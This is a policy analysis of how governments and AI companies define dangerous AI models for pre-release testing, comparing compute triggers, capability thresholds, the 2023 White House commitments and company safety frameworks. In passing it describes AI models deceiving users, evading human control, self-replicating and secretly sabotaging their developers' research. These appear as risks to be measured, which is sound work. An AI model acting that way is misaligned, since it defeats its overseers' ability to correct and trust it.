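# Defining a "dangerous AI system" for government evaluation before release

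## What the definition has to do

In pre-release evaluation, a government body tests an AI model, or commissions the testing, before the developer offers the model to the public. The testers look for abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as help with making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, announced the first US agreements in August 2024 in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the department access to their major new models before and after release. By May 2026 the department's testing centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

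Officials who run such a programme have to decide which models to test, and then whether the results make a model dangerous. They cannot test every model, because developers release far more in a year than any government could test, and most would be of no use to someone planning an attack. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper written in late 2024, explains that nobody can enforce or comply with a rule about a category of product without some way to tell whether a given product belongs to it. There is no single correct definition. *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Cavello, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a handbook for legislators, treats legal definitions of AI as choices that depend on context and that determine who falls under a law and who enforces it.

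### Trigger and capability threshold

The question "is this a dangerous AI system?" runs two decisions together: whether to examine a model, and what to conclude after examining it.

The trigger is the test that decides whether a developer must submit a model. It must be easy to apply, because it has to be applied to every new model. The result must also come early, because a company that learns a week before launch that its model needs a month of government testing will either miss the launch or skip the testing. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, meets both requirements. A developer can estimate it before training starts, and others can check it. But compute does not measure danger. *Legal Considerations* describes it as a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and warns that definitions built on nested proxies tend to stop serving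 their purpose.

The capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a model counts as dangerous and needs stronger safeguards. Checking a model against it can be slow and expensive, because evaluators do so only for models that the trigger has already picked out. But the threshold has to reflect how much harm the ability could cause.

Suppose a rule uses one number both to choose which models to test and to decide which are dangerous, and it counts a model as dangerous if its training took more than 10^26 operations. A large company trains a general assistant that crosses the line, and weeks of testing turn up nothing that would help anyone build a weapon. A small laboratory trains a model on virus genomes with a thousandth of the computation, and the model turns out to be good at redesigning viruses. The rule would classify the assistant as dangerous but not the virus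 model. Suppose instead that a model counts as dangerous if it solves 60% of a set of hard virology problems. That score is much more closely tied to harm, and it would catch the virus model. But nobody knows the score until the developer has trained the model and specialists have tested it, so finding out which models need testing would require testing all of them.

Existing rules have used both dangerous abilities and training compute to define the models they cover. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, contained a long definition based on dangerous abilities and a placeholder compute threshold for reporting purposes. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so the order did not treat one number as suitable for every hazard. It used the term "dual-use foundation model" for both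 definitions, so a model that only crossed the compute threshold got a label meant for models that pose a serious risk to security. The EU AI Act also uses both kinds of evidence. It presumes that models above a certain amount of compute have "high impact capabilities", and the European Commission can also designate a model below that amount if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The current US order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, Executive Order 14409, June 2026), again uses a single term, "covered frontier model", for both the models the government wants early access to and those whose cyber abilities cross a classified threshold. A note by the law firm Cooley, *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), contrasts this with the EU's public criteria. A developer cannot apply a classified threshold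 to its own model, so it has to ask whether the model is covered, and the order provides a channel for asking.

### The basic terms

A model is the trained network, and a system is the model together with the tools, instructions and safeguards around it. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as trained parameters and architecture, and a system as a model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. They screened 896 academic records, reviewed more than 80 official and technical documents, and found 83 definitions of systems and 43 of models, many of them vague about the boundary between the two.

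The boundary between a model and the system built on it affects who is responsible for what. In a Chinese criminal case over an app called AlienChat, which produced obscene material, the court blamed the app's developers rather than the underlying model, because components they had added elicited the behaviour. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used in training. OpenAI restored the service by adding disclosures to it, though the data may well have remained in the model. Pre-release testing has the same difficulty. An evaluator who examines only the finished product learns about that product, but a thief or a business customer can put the same model into another product with different instructions and no filters. Evaluators therefore have to look for the dangerous ability in the model, even though they can only observe it through some system.

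A capability is something a model can do when a person tries to get it to. A tendency to misbehave, which researchers often call propensity, is what the model does without anyone wanting it, such as deceiving its user or working around a restriction to finish a task. A model that is skilled at hacking is dangerous in a criminal's hands even if it follows instructions, and dangerous in anyone's hands if it doesn't. Executive Order 14110 listed the evasion of human control "through means of deception or obfuscation" alongside weapons and cyberattacks as a dangerous ability. Evasion is strictly an ability, but people worry about it because a model might use it unasked.

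A hazard is a possible source of harm. Risk also includes how likely the harm is and how bad it would be in particular circumstances. A model that can write working attack code is a hazard, and the risk depends on who can use it, what obstacles they face and how well the targets defend themselves. A model that only government agencies will use poses different risks from the same model on a public website. *Legal Considerations* identifies one advantage of defining models by risk directly: a government could leave out very capable models that are demonstrably low-risk. But risk is even harder to measure than capability. This is probably the best reason to have the capability threshold describe the hazard and to weigh the circumstances later, when deciding about release.

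Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available means, such as a search engine, a textbook or a model already on the market. A chatbot may answer every question about pathogens correctly and still give no uplift if the same information is in any university library. The 2023 order describes uplift when it refers to "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to weapons, but it does not specify how much lowering is substantial or which non-experts are covered.

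Elicitation is how testers try to bring out the most a model can do, such as by writing better instructions, connecting tools, allowing many attempts or training the model a little further. A low score after weak elicitation means very little, because a determined user may try harder than the tester did. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this by including models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" the dangerous performance.

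Safeguards are the measures that keep a dangerous capability from being used: refusals, filters, limits on who gets access, and protection of the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft. Under the 2023 order, a model met the definition even if it reached users with safeguards in place. Similarly, NIST reports that developers frequently give US testers versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testing these versions measures the model's capability, but finding out how well the safeguards hold requires testing the version that people will get.

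Finally, release usually happens in stages. A company's own staff use a model first, perhaps for months, then selected partners may get it, then the public. Even during internal use, a model with access to the company's computers can do damage there, and its weights can be stolen. The definition therefore has to specify which stage "before release" refers to. Under Executive Order 14409, for example, the government's period of access (up to 30 days) comes before release to trusted partners, so it can end well before the public sees the model. Testers can generally measure capabilities only after training, so a definition based on capabilities can govern release but comes too late to govern training.

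### The two errors

A definition can cover a model that is harmless, and it can miss one that is dangerous.

When the definition covers a harmless model, the developer loses staff time and exposes trade secrets, and its customers wait longer for the release. Evaluators also have less time for another model that may need it more, a serious problem when their budget is small. The US testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

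When the definition misses a dangerous model, most of the harm falls on people who had no say in the matter, such as the patients of a hospital whose network goes down. They can't object in advance, because a missed model attracts no attention until something goes wrong. A company that falls under a rule it considers too broad knows this at once and can complain to legislators. This imbalance is likely to make definitions narrower, so that they miss more dangerous models.

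The history of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, fits that expectation. *Legal Considerations* recounts that the May 2024 version covered models trained with more than a set amount of compute *or* models with similar performance. After opponents argued that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and covered only models that were above the compute threshold *and* cost more than $100 million to train. The earlier version could have covered capable models trained with little compute. The cost condition changed nothing in the short term, since training at that scale already cost more than $100 million, but as compute got cheaper it would have excluded models above the compute threshold, however capable they were.

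A vague definition leads some companies to comply, out of caution, with rules that do not apply to them. Others break the rules without realising it and are punished. The public gets less protection and pays for more litigation.

The errors also weigh differently at the trigger for testing and at the threshold for holding a model back. Suppose, as a rough example with invented figures, that testing a model costs $1 million, that holding it back costs its developer and users $500 million, and that a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm, which testing and holding it back would prevent. Testing is then worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above roughly 1 in 50,000 ($1 million divided by $50 billion), while holding it back is worthwhile only above 1 in 100 ($500 million divided by $50 billion). These probabilities differ by a factor of 500, so a single cutoff can't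 be right for both decisions.

A good trigger for testing will cover many models that turn out to be harmless, because testing a harmless model delays it by some weeks, while a dangerous model that the trigger misses gets no further examination. A high rate of false alarms is therefore not in itself a sign of bad drafting. This argument is weaker when testers are scarce, because testing one model can then mean leaving another untested.

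### Who evaluates now

In the United States, the main civilian tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements with companies carry the older name. It relies on those agreements for access to models. All five major US laboratories had signed voluntary agreements by May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. The centre's position is insecure. In November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, ABC News reported. The White House also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials onto its own staff, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that politics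 will affect the findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

The National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, gets its role from Executive Order 14409. Its director sets the classified cyber threshold and decides which models cross it. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) criticises this arrangement because the same office sets and applies the standard, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Companies also take part voluntarily here, and under its own terms the order cannot be read as a licensing requirement. Still, a top NSA official said that the agency wants access to "all" models, as reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

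The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the British government's science and technology department, also tests models by agreement with developers. Britain has no AI law requiring a company to hand over a model.

The AI Act gives the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, the power to designate a model as posing systemic risk, demand access to evaluate it, and fine a company that refuses. These powers are for enforcing the Act's obligations, but a developer does not need the office's approval before launching a model.

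## The 2023 commitments and the models they covered

Leading AI companies made their first major promises to governments in 2023. In July, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023). Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions*, 2024). The July and September 2023 signatories made nearly the same promises, but for different models.

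### The two scope clauses

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (July 2023) limits its model-specific promises to generative models that are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". It lists GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and, for image generation, DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (September 2023) instead sets the threshold at "the current most advanced model produced by the company making the commitment", so a September signatory compares a new model only with its own models rather than with the whole industry's. Neither document makes clear whether the September wording also replaced the July wording for the first seven companies.

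Some of the promises, such as supporting research on bias and privacy, are not about particular models, so the scope clause does not limit them. The promises about testing, public reports and protecting unreleased weights apply only to the models that clause covers.

The July companies promised to red-team every major public release within scope, which means having people deliberately try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. The testers, some from outside the company, were to examine whether the model makes it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it helps find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They were also to examine its use of tools and control of physical systems, its ability to copy itself, and societal risks such as discrimination.

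The September companies accepted the same list but agreed to attend to these risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". A company that makes an image generator for marketing, for example, does not have to test whether the generator can replicate itself. But each company must judge what is relevant to its own model before running the tests.

Neither text gives a government the right to test anything. The company chooses the outside testers, described as "independent domain experts", and the companies agreed only to "engage closely" with governments as appropriate. The texts also don't specify what happens if the tests go badly. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the July companies did not say how red-teaming results would affect the decision to release, or whether outside experts would see the release version or an earlier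 one that might still change. Both scope clauses therefore trigger testing but set no capability threshold.

### What "current" means

The word "current" appears in both clauses, and it can refer to two different dates.

On a fixed reading, "current" refers to the day the companies signed, so the July 2023 threshold stays at the level of GPT-4 and its contemporaries. The wording gives this reading some support, because it mentions "currently released models" and names them. The commitments would then apply to any later model that outperforms GPT-4, whenever it is released. They would cover more models each year, including many by 2026 that are far behind the leaders.

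On a moving reading, "current" refers to the day of each new release. A model is in scope only if it beats everything on the market then, which probably means a few models a year. The text also supports this reading, since the named models follow an "e.g." and a frontier ordinarily moves. A list of 2023 models would also be an odd measure for commitments that the companies intended to last until regulation replaced them, with no set end date.

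A threshold that moves with each stronger release probably fits the word "frontier" better, but it is harder to apply. A company begins testing a model months before launch. If a rival releases a stronger one in the meantime, the company's model drops out of scope, although it is as dangerous as before. A date in the clause would have removed this ambiguity. Neither text gives a measure for "overall more powerful", so a model that is better than GPT-4 at chemistry but worse at everything else might or might not qualify. A list of tests would have helped with this.

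The same two readings apply to the September clause, with the company's own best model as the threshold. The choice of reading matters for a company's lesser products. If a September signatory released a small, cheap model in 2025 that beat its 2023 flagship but not its 2025 flagship, the model would be in scope on the fixed reading and out of scope on the moving one. The clause sets no threshold for a company that had never produced a model. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, note that some signatories largely do not develop models, and they recommend tailoring commitments to a company's place in the supply chain.

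There is a little evidence of how signatories applied the July clause. OpenAI (2023) told the British government that it had tested its image generator DALL-E 3 "within the scope of our voluntary commitments". The testers looked for visual instructions that would help someone make weapons and found minimal risk. Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) calls DALL-E 3 "a new frontier model" and counts Microsoft's testing of an image product towards its White House promise. Both companies evidently accepted that an image model could be in scope even if it could not do what GPT-4 does. But DALL-E 3 was an improvement on DALL-E 2, the model named in July, so the example does not show which reading of "current" the companies had in mind.

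### Three models that test the clauses

Suppose three models come out in 2025, when the leading models are well ahead of GPT-4. A second-tier company releases its best model yet, which is still weaker than GPT-4. Another company, which used to trail the field, releases a model exactly as good as the leader's. A third company, whose main product is a general assistant, releases a model, trained on genetic sequences, that can redesign viruses and do little else. The table shows which of these models the companies would have to test.

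| Model | July text, fixed reading | July text, moving reading | September text, fixed reading | September text, moving reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's best yet, below GPT-4 | Escapes | Escapes | In scope | In scope |
| Equal to the 2025 leader | In scope | Escapes | In scope | In scope |
| Narrow biology model | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |

The July text does not cover the second-tier model because GPT-4 is already more capable, but the September text does because the model is more capable than the company's own earlier ones. Leaving it out would probably have done little harm in 2023. Experts who tested GPT-4 for OpenAI found that it could save several hours of research on weapons questions compared with ordinary search tools, but that access to it alone was not enough to let someone build a weapon. A weaker general model would presumably have helped less.

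Omitting the model equal to the leader is more serious. Its dangerous abilities may be as great as the leader's, and the leading company's tests do not show how well its rival's safeguards hold. The model is in scope on the fixed reading only because the leaders had moved past GPT-4 by 2025. Had it come out in autumn 2023, level with GPT-4, it would have fallen outside the July text on both readings. Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, noticed this within days of the announcement and wrote in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that the promises did not apply to systems as capable as GPT-4 or less capable.

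The British government avoided this gap a few months later. For its AI Safety Summit, it defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models" (quoted in Norton Rose Fulbright's *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks*, 2023), which includes a model that only equals the leader. But "today's" is as ambiguous as "current", and the definition still excludes the biology model because that model is not general-purpose.

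The biology model is out of scope in every column of the table, since nobody would call it "overall" more powerful than a general assistant. The September text would cover it if its developer made only biology models and this was the best of them, but no such specialist signed. Fist thought that voluntary commitments from the makers of narrow systems would be nearly impossible to get, because so many organisations can build such systems. As an example of the danger, his colleague Caleb Withers noted in the same CNAS commentary that researchers had repurposed a generative drug-discovery tool to find thousands of potential chemical weapons.

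The September clause leaves fewer gaps than the July clause, but it also covers many models that pose no danger, such as a slightly better image generator from a company that makes only image generators. When a clause determines which models are tested, including harmless models is usually a less serious mistake than missing dangerous ones.

### The first company definitions of danger

The White House clauses rank models against one another, but a model's rank, like its training compute, is only a proxy for danger. In autumn 2023, some companies began to describe danger in terms of what a model could do.

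Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) took effect on 19 September, a week after the second White House announcement. The policy covers catastrophes that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but do not raise the risk much, because they are too unreliable or add too little to what a search engine offers.

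A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it "would substantially increase the risk of deliberately-caused catastrophic harm" compared with having search engines and textbooks. It also reaches ASL-3 if it achieves a 50% success rate on a list of tasks that test whether it could gather resources and keep itself running without human help. Anthropic counted any ability that further work could bring out for less than 1% of the original training cost. A model's trained refusals do not lower its level, because a thief could remove them within that budget.

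Anthropic left other companies' language models out of the baseline. If it had included them, each dangerous model on the market would have made the next one look acceptable, a "race to the bottom" that Anthropic warns of in its policy. The July clause has the same flaw if it is read as setting a standard that moves with new releases, because a rival's stronger release would then remove a model from scope.

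The policy also set a timetable for testing, independent of any launch. Anthropic would test every three months, and during training after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computation. It designed the tests to give warning before a model reached the threshold. If a model came close to ASL-3 before the required security was ready, Anthropic would pause training. It would release an ASL-3 model only if leading experts spent many hours trying to get help from the model that significantly enabled a catastrophe, and failed.

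At the end of October, the seven companies that had signed the White House commitments in July published safety policies at the British government's request. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists nine areas the policies were to address, starting with how a company would manage risk as its models became more capable. Most of the companies offered no thresholds. OpenAI said that it was developing a framework, and that a joint board with Microsoft already had to approve releases "above a certain capability threshold". It did not specify that threshold, which GPT-4 was the first model to reach.

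Google DeepMind's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) describes a different approach that the company was considering. Before training a new model, the company might assign it to a risk category by comparing its expected performance with that of similar earlier models and allowing a margin for error. Staff would then check during training that the model was not doing much better than predicted, and an expert committee could relax the precautions afterwards. This would give a company time to prepare, but it works badly for an ability that no earlier model had. Google DeepMind was still developing its tests for dangerous abilities and thought the models of the time were unlikely to need the new methods.

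*Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by fifteen researchers including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared six of the policies, leaving out Inflection's, with 42 practices that the government had recommended, and gave up to two points for each practice. Anthropic scored 82%, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Only Anthropic had published a policy on scaling capabilities, and Microsoft referred to the one OpenAI was writing. The scores measure how well the documents matched the government's list, so a company could score well by describing good practices that it did not follow.

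The policies also differed in which dangers they acknowledged. Soares and Gray (2023), in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, noted that Google DeepMind cited help with assembling a bioweapon as an example of a dangerous failure, while Microsoft did not mention biological or nuclear risks or catastrophes. Soares and Gray considered none of the policies close to adequate, and they wanted independent assessors to estimate the risk from each company instead of relying on what companies wrote about themselves.

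OpenAI released its thresholds on 18 December 2023 in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. The framework rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats; persuasion; and autonomy. In the CBRN category, a model is "medium" if it gives experts meaningfully better help with a known threat. It is "high" if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or helps someone with basic training, such as an introductory biology course, to create a known one. Enabling anyone to create a known one is one of the conditions for "critical".

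OpenAI would rate each model before release, both with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if it was rated medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop a model further only if it was rated high or lower. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests whenever effective compute more than doubled, a shorter interval than Anthropic's. It called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

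The two companies would have reached different conclusions about some models. If a model gave professional virologists substantial help with a known pathogen but was no use to students, OpenAI would have rated it medium and could have released it. Under Anthropic's policy, which does not distinguish between helping experts and helping beginners, the same help could have put the model at ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI's version is easier to test, since evaluators know whom to recruit. But it allows a company to release a model that increases the threat from the few experts who are already dangerous, on the grounds that experts have reputations to protect.

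There was a similar gap on autonomy. OpenAI's framework rated a model that could reliably rent a server and complete paid freelance work as only medium, and its "critical" level included being able to survive and replicate profitably in the outside world. Anthropic's ASL-3 began when laboratory tests showed early signs of that ability. On persuasion, OpenAI rated a model as high if it was as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", while Anthropic's policy left misinformation to the company's other work. Both companies have since rewritten these policies, and OpenAI has moved persuasion out of its framework (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*).

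### The summit's promise on government testing

At the British summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, governments discussed who should do the testing. Ten countries and the European Union took part in the session on testing, along with Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. China did not take part in that session. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), governments recognised their "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken" on frontier models developed in their countries. Tests of potentially harmful capabilities "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed". Britain launched its AI Safety Institute, now UK AISI, which aimed to be ready to evaluate the next generation of models, including those due for release in 2024.

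In a press release, the UK government presented this as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for deciding whether their models were safe. The statement itself is weaker, because it does not oblige any company to hand over a model, set a deadline for giving it to testers, or describe what kind of access they need. It also does not specify which models need testing.

This vagueness makes it hard to settle whether a company kept its commitments. A government that received a model too late could point to the agreement on testing before deployment. The company could answer that it had only recognised the importance of working together and had never promised access to a particular model by a particular date. It could also offer an hour of conversation with a finished product and call that external testing.

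A year later, there was little public evidence of such access. Wang and colleagues looked for companies that had shared non-public information with a government, and by the end of 2024 they could credit only OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the 16 White House signatories. Both received credit for their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI. The researchers could not count any access that other companies may have given in confidence. All 16 signatories had joined the institute's consortium, but this did not earn credit because the researchers found no evidence that companies used it to share non-public information with the government.

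### Whether companies kept the White House promises

Wang and colleagues carried out the first comprehensive study of the White House commitments. They broke the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the original wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. They accepted only evidence that a company had itself published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 cases (about 76%), and the whole team settled the rest. Much of the disagreement came from the wording of the promises, because it is hard to say, for example, what a company must do to be "advancing privacy".

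The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple, which signed much later than the others, came last with 13%. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The researchers think the July group more likely did better because the promises suited its business better than because it had slightly more time. Every company in both groups had at least 15 months.

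The results on testing are less encouraging than the average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered all the risks on the White House list. Every company published something about what its models could do, which also helps to sell the models. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average score for that commitment as both 17% and 22.9%, but the individual scores it reports average about 17%.

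Some high scores are also less informative than they look. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but many of them make no models that produce either. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

A low score shows that a company published too little evidence, not that it broke a promise. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies had not agreed to publish proof, and details of how they protect their weights could help a thief. A high score does not show that the commitments changed a company's behaviour, because the company might have done the same without them. In 2024, *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven companies about their progress and also found more evidence of red-teaming and watermarking than of information sharing, according to Wang and colleagues' summary.

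The scope clauses also make the promises harder to check. For questions about a particular model, the researchers scored each company's flagship as of the end of 2024, without first deciding whether it met the White House definition. They had reason to, since the September text refers to a company's most advanced model and the July text names several flagships. But a July signatory whose flagship was weaker than GPT-4 had not promised to red-team it, so the company could score zero on those questions without breaking its promise.

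## How companies' definitions of danger differ now

The White House promises of 2023 led to testing but did not set a level of danger. In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies agreed to set such levels themselves by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds above which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. They did not agree on common thresholds. Four more companies joined later, and by December 2025 twelve had published frameworks, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve.

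Governments have since built companies' safety frameworks into law without setting the thresholds themselves. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that covers the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risk. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) points out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, requires signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached.

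The six frameworks that matter most here are those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In December 2026 Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since July, as current. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April of that year. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but in September it still rated its newest model under the 2025 text. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) also published a separate governance framework, which explains how its practices meet legal requirements and does not change the thresholds. For the other four companies, this section uses the wording METR quoted in December 2025.

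The companies differ first on how much harm counts. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, about the same scale as in Anthropic's 2023 policy. Anthropic has since dropped the numbers and now uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems as examples. An attack that killed 5,000 people would meet OpenAI's definition, but it is unclear whether it would be catastrophic under Anthropic's.

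### Biology

The frameworks are most alike on biological weapons, but even there they differ on whom a model must help to count as dangerous and what alternative that help is compared with.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | Which weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Known |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model does all the work | Not stated | Novel (also regulated agents if the model does all the work) |
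| Anthropic, non-novel | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Existing kinds that could cause a catastrophe |
| Anthropic, novel | A well-funded team without a world-leading specialist | The best AI models of 2023 | Novel, at least as harmful as COVID-19 |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Not specified |
| Meta, three outcomes | Low-, moderate- or high-skill groups, depending on the weapon | What frontier AI would "uniquely enable" | Known and novel |
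| Microsoft, High | People with a science education, or PhD-level experts | Public information (implied) | Known for the former, novel for the latter |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled people, or experts | Public information (implied) | Known for the former, highly dangerous novel ones for the latter |

xAI's framework is hard to fit into such a table because, as METR notes, it relies heavily on scores in quantitative benchmarks. Its text describes thresholds and metrics that the company "may utilize", so it is not clear that a given score would oblige xAI to do anything.

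OpenAI's 2021 baseline predates ChatGPT, so help that every chatbot on the market already offers still counts towards the threshold. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is 2023, so help that GPT-4 and its contemporaries could give doesn't count. For non-novel weapons, Anthropic's current policy requires that a model "significantly help", but it no longer specifies a baseline, whereas the 2023 version used search engines and textbooks.

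OpenAI's framework has largely stopped covering models that help experts with known weapons. In 2023 it would have rated such a model "medium", but the 2025 version has only High and Critical levels, and neither mentions this case. Microsoft still has a medium level for models that give PhD-level experts some assistance with a known threat.

Anthropic has rewritten its upper threshold more than once. In March 2025, a model met it if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state weapons programme. Since May 2026, a model meets it if it can take the place of a specialist whose skills only a few hundred people in the world have, for a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. With the model's help, the team must be able to complete every step from designing an agent to spreading it. OpenAI's Critical level requires only that the model enable an expert to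 "develop" a novel threat. A model that solved the design problem but did not help with production or delivery could therefore be Critical for OpenAI and below Anthropic's threshold.

The frameworks also treat refusals differently. Google DeepMind defines its levels by what a model could do "absent mitigation measures", so training the model to refuse does not lower its level. Microsoft gives its lowest rating to a model that either "does not respond to queries" about such attacks or repeats public information. Under a literal reading of this definition, a dangerous model that refuses reliably could be rated low. Microsoft's framework also commits the company to eliciting a model's full capabilities, which may prevent this in practice.

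### Cyberattacks

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-protected target or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws that matter in practice. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention. A model is also Critical if it can invent and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

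These definitions depend on how much the model does alone. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that AI could give human hackers an enormous boost before it automates their work, which such definitions could miss. That gap is serious for attacks by a skilled criminal gang, which can supply the human judgement itself, but matters less for attacks by people with no skills, since they need the automation.

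Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI list cyberattacks among the threats they assess. Anthropic's 2025 policy did too, but the threshold table in version 3.4 has no row for them. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's highest cyber level without crossing any of Anthropic's misuse thresholds. Anthropic can still restrict such a model, and its policy leaves some risks to other measures, such as its rules for users. But a government definition of danger based only on this policy would not cover cyberattacks.

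### AI research and loss of control

Several companies treat a model that speeds up AI research as dangerous, because other dangerous abilities could then arrive faster than anyone can prepare for them. A model reaches OpenAI's High level when it helps the company as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024. The Critical level requires either a superhuman research agent or progress at five times the 2024 speed for several months.

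A model crosses Anthropic's line if it doubles the pace of AI progress, or if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold a year, from three times the computation and algorithms three times as efficient, the line is an 81-fold improvement in a year (9 × 9) rather than 18-fold. The baseline is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. A company whose AI tripled the pace of progress would cross Anthropic's line but still be well short of the speed in OpenAI's Critical definition.

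The doubling must also show up in overall progress. If AI tools double a company's speed while a shortage of chips halves it, the company is moving no faster than before and, under a July 2026 clarification, has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic reasons that the trend may be continuing in this case, not accelerating. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

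Loss of control is the danger that a model itself acts against its developers or users. Anthropic's threshold for it depends partly on how people use the model. It applies to systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that are capable enough that they could plausibly sabotage something important in secret. The main example is an AI company's research assistant, since it might influence how its successors are trained or tested. The same model running on a laptop without such access might not meet the threshold.

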